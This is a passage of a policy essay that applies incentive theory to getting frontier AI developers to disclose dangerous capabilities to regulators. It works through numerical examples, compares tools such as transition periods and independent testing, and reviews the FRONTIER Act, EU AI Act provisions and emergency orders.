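Each worker who comes forward, whether early or late, gets most of the reward soon afterwards, and the payments then shrink to zero. The employer prefers to pay early because it cannot take back a payment already made. But it cannot pay the whole reward at once, because high-cost workers would then take the money and quit.

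Disclosure also has to be worth what the employer pays for it. In a numerical example in the paper, high-cost workers have a cost of 3 per unit. If both sides are very patient, low-cost workers reveal that they are low-cost when their cost is 2 per unit, but not when it is 2.5. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, small cost differences are the hardest to reveal.

An AI regulator applying this result would reward disclosure immediately, for example with a faster review, instead of promising lenient treatment in five years. It would also have to keep its promises in public. The White House framework of August 2026 falls short here because it is unpublished and a developer cannot easily tell whether officials have kept their word to a competitor.

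The main difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. Ekmekci and colleagues show that when the number of workers is fixed and finite, and everyone is patient enough, no one discloses anything. After the last disclosure, the employer has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to keep its promises. The last worker foresees this and stays silent. The second-to-last worker is then the last who might disclose, and stays silent for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

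A steady supply of new workers can restore disclosure, and Ekmekci and colleagues expect any lasting need for new information to have a similar effect. New AI models may create such a need. A regulator that breaks a promise about this year's model will probably learn less about next year's, even if the same four companies build every model.

### Six practical tools

Regulators do not need an exact version of either theory to make disclosure less costly. They can combine several simpler tools, each with its own weakness:

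| Tool | What it assumes | What it gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Dangers can wait for the next review | Developers know how long a rule will last | Developers time their results around the date |
| Published criteria for revision | The regulator knows in advance which evidence matters | Developers can safely disclose everything else | Developers hide the results that meet the criteria |
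| Standards based on the whole industry | Developers do not coordinate | One good result moves the standard less | A few developers hold back together |
| Lighter penalties for self-reported problems | The regulator might find the problem anyway | More reports of incidents and violations | A strong capability is not a violation |
| Transition periods | The danger is not immediate | Disclosure costs the developer less | Harm occurs during the wait |
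| Independent testing | Testers have enough access and skill | The regulator depends less on disclosure | Tests are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong |

Fixed review dates protect developers only if they also rule out earlier revisions. A law that requires a review "at least" once a year sets no minimum time between changes. A regulator can make it harder for developers to time their results by judging everything they did since the last review instead of just their most recent report.

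Criteria work best when they are published before a developer knows its own results. In the licensing example, the developer revealed its model if it thought the chance of a stricter rule was below two thirds. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* makes a related argument about cleaner technology, that in some situations the government does best to threaten regulation and carry out the threat only some of the time, and that this policy can be credible and time-consistent.

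Published criteria can give a developer the same odds of a stricter rule as a coin toss, which nobody would accept from an AI regulator. Suppose a developer expects a 60% chance that a new model will meet the criteria for a stricter rule, under which it would lose 45. It would agree in advance to disclose the results, because its expected loss is 0.6 × 45, or 27, which is less than the 30 it would lose by concealing the model. Once it has seen the results, the chance is either zero or 100%, and a developer with a dangerous model would rather conceal it. The regulator should therefore get the agreement before the test, or have an independent tester send it the results directly.

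A standard based on the whole industry reduces what each developer loses by doing well. In Weitzman's example, the regulator built half of every improvement into the next target, and the firm lost 83% of its reward. If four developers share a target that follows their average performance, one developer's improvement moves the target only a quarter as far, so that developer loses about 21% of its reward. The other three bear the rest of the loss, so they have a reason to discourage the improvement.

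Lighter penalties for self-reporting can encourage developers to disclose violations, but they usually don't help with alarming capabilities. If a developer has broken a rule and expects a 20% chance of being caught and fined $100 million, it should report itself if the reduced fine is below $20 million. But a developer that discovers an alarming capability has usually broken no rule. It is trying to avoid the next requirement, and a smaller fine doesn't change that.

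A regulator can also restrict how officials use what they learn. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes "walled gardens" for automated decision-making, which limit both who sees information and what they may do with it. An AI regulator might let government testers see a developer's unpublished scores on condition that nobody uses them to set that developer's requirements for a year. Officials would find it hard to honour that condition if the scores were alarming.

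The same paper suggests phased disclosure, in which organisations would first reveal facts that are hard to manipulate, such as data sources, and give more detail only if those facts raise doubts. This saves work for everyone, but it rewards a developer for making its first answers look harmless.

### A transition period in the licensing example

In the original example, concealing a strong model cost the developer 30 in lost sales, and revealing it led to a rule that cost 45 after discounting. Now suppose the regulator introduces the rule partway through the next period. As in the audit example, the unregulated model does harm of 100 over the whole period, whether or not the developer conceals its strength, and the rule prevents that harm at a cost of 50. The last column adds harm and compliance costs but excludes lost sales.

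| Share of the period before the rule applies | Discounted cost of revealing | What the developer does | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | Conceals | 100 |
| 20% | 36 | Conceals | 100 |
| 40% | 27 | Reveals | 70 |
| 60% | 18 | Reveals | 80 |
| 100% | 0 | Reveals | 100 |

The developer reveals its model once the transition is longer than a third of the period. Extending the transition further only prolongs the harm, so the regulator should choose the shortest one that still produces disclosure.

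If some developers would have revealed their models anyway, the transition delays a rule that the regulator could have applied to them at once. With a wait of 40%, the transition reduces the total loss only if fewer than 60% of capable developers would have been open without it. Suppose half of them would have been. The average loss without a transition is then 75, halfway between 50 and 100, so the transition reduces it slightly, to 70. If 80% would have been open, the average loss without a transition is 60, and the transition raises it to 70.

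### What the FRONTIER Act contains

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, includes most of these tools, but often where developers need them least. To revise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, the Under Secretary would have to follow stated criteria, such as changes in training costs and hardware efficiency, and publish the reasons for each decision. A change could not apply to earlier obligations. But these thresholds can only go up, which releases developers from duties. The minimum safety requirements can become stricter, and the bill sets no comparable criteria and no 180-day wait for changing them.

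Under the bill, developers would have less reason to hide new safety methods than under the EU's state-of-the-art standard for filters against non-consensual intimate images. A large developer's safety framework would have to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" practices, and a method that only one company uses is not yet widely accepted.

The bill has no lighter penalty for developers that report their own problems. Developers could report incidents confidentially, and the bill would not punish a false statement in a transparency report if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could also sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer whose report showed that it had broken its own safety framework would be giving them evidence.

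An independent verifier would normally lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This leniency, which developers would not get, gives verifiers a strong reason to report what they find.

Verifiers would report on the largest developers at least every six months. They would also have seven days to report if new capabilities invalidated an earlier finding. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read the results first and then decide whether to disclose them.

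### What EU rules contain

The EU has some of the same tools. The AI Act includes criteria for revising the compute threshold, an objection period that gives developers some warning, and an effectively open-ended transition for high-risk systems already on the market.

These protections do not cover the Commission's power to designate individual models, and a developer's own results may well determine whether its model is designated. The developer can ask for a reassessment, which gives it a reason to disclose evidence that its model is safe, but not evidence that it is dangerous.

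### What if capability jumps?

Predictable rules can be dangerous when AI progress is hard to foresee. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a regulator that promised not to change its rules for a year would end up applying them to very different models. Progress in a particular area can be even more sudden, as with the jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol in June to GPT-6 Astra by September.

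A speed limit would address this by restricting how far models can advance between reviews. But it would fail if capability jumped without a matching rise in whatever the regulator measures. A cap on training compute would be especially vulnerable to such jumps.

The other answer is an exception for serious danger, like the one in the nuclear backfit rule. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would serve this purpose. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The bill would limit this power much more than the export controls of June 2026 limited the Commerce Department:

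- The order would have to state the basis for the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
- The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, although the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent.
- At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
- The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts after the first one lapsed.

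A government could still try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign militaries. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer might lose its model for up to 45 days.

Some supporters of the bill think it would let the government act too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting verifiers improve their methods instead of writing one test into law. But Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

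Broader emergency powers would make disclosure riskier again. In the transition example with a wait of 40%, suppose an emergency order would impose the rule immediately. The developer would then reveal its model only if it thought the chance of such an order was below about 17%. With a wait of 60%, it would reveal the model at a chance of up to 44%, but society would bear the harm for longer whenever the regulator did not issue an order. The developers with the most dangerous models would expect the highest chance of an order, so they would be the most likely to stay silent.

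Independent testing can reduce this conflict, though no choice of dates or criteria removes it. The more a regulator can find out without a developer's help, the less it loses by reacting quickly. In the earlier audit example, a modest chance of exposure and a fine were enough to make developers reveal their models, even though the regulator then imposed the strict rule immediately.
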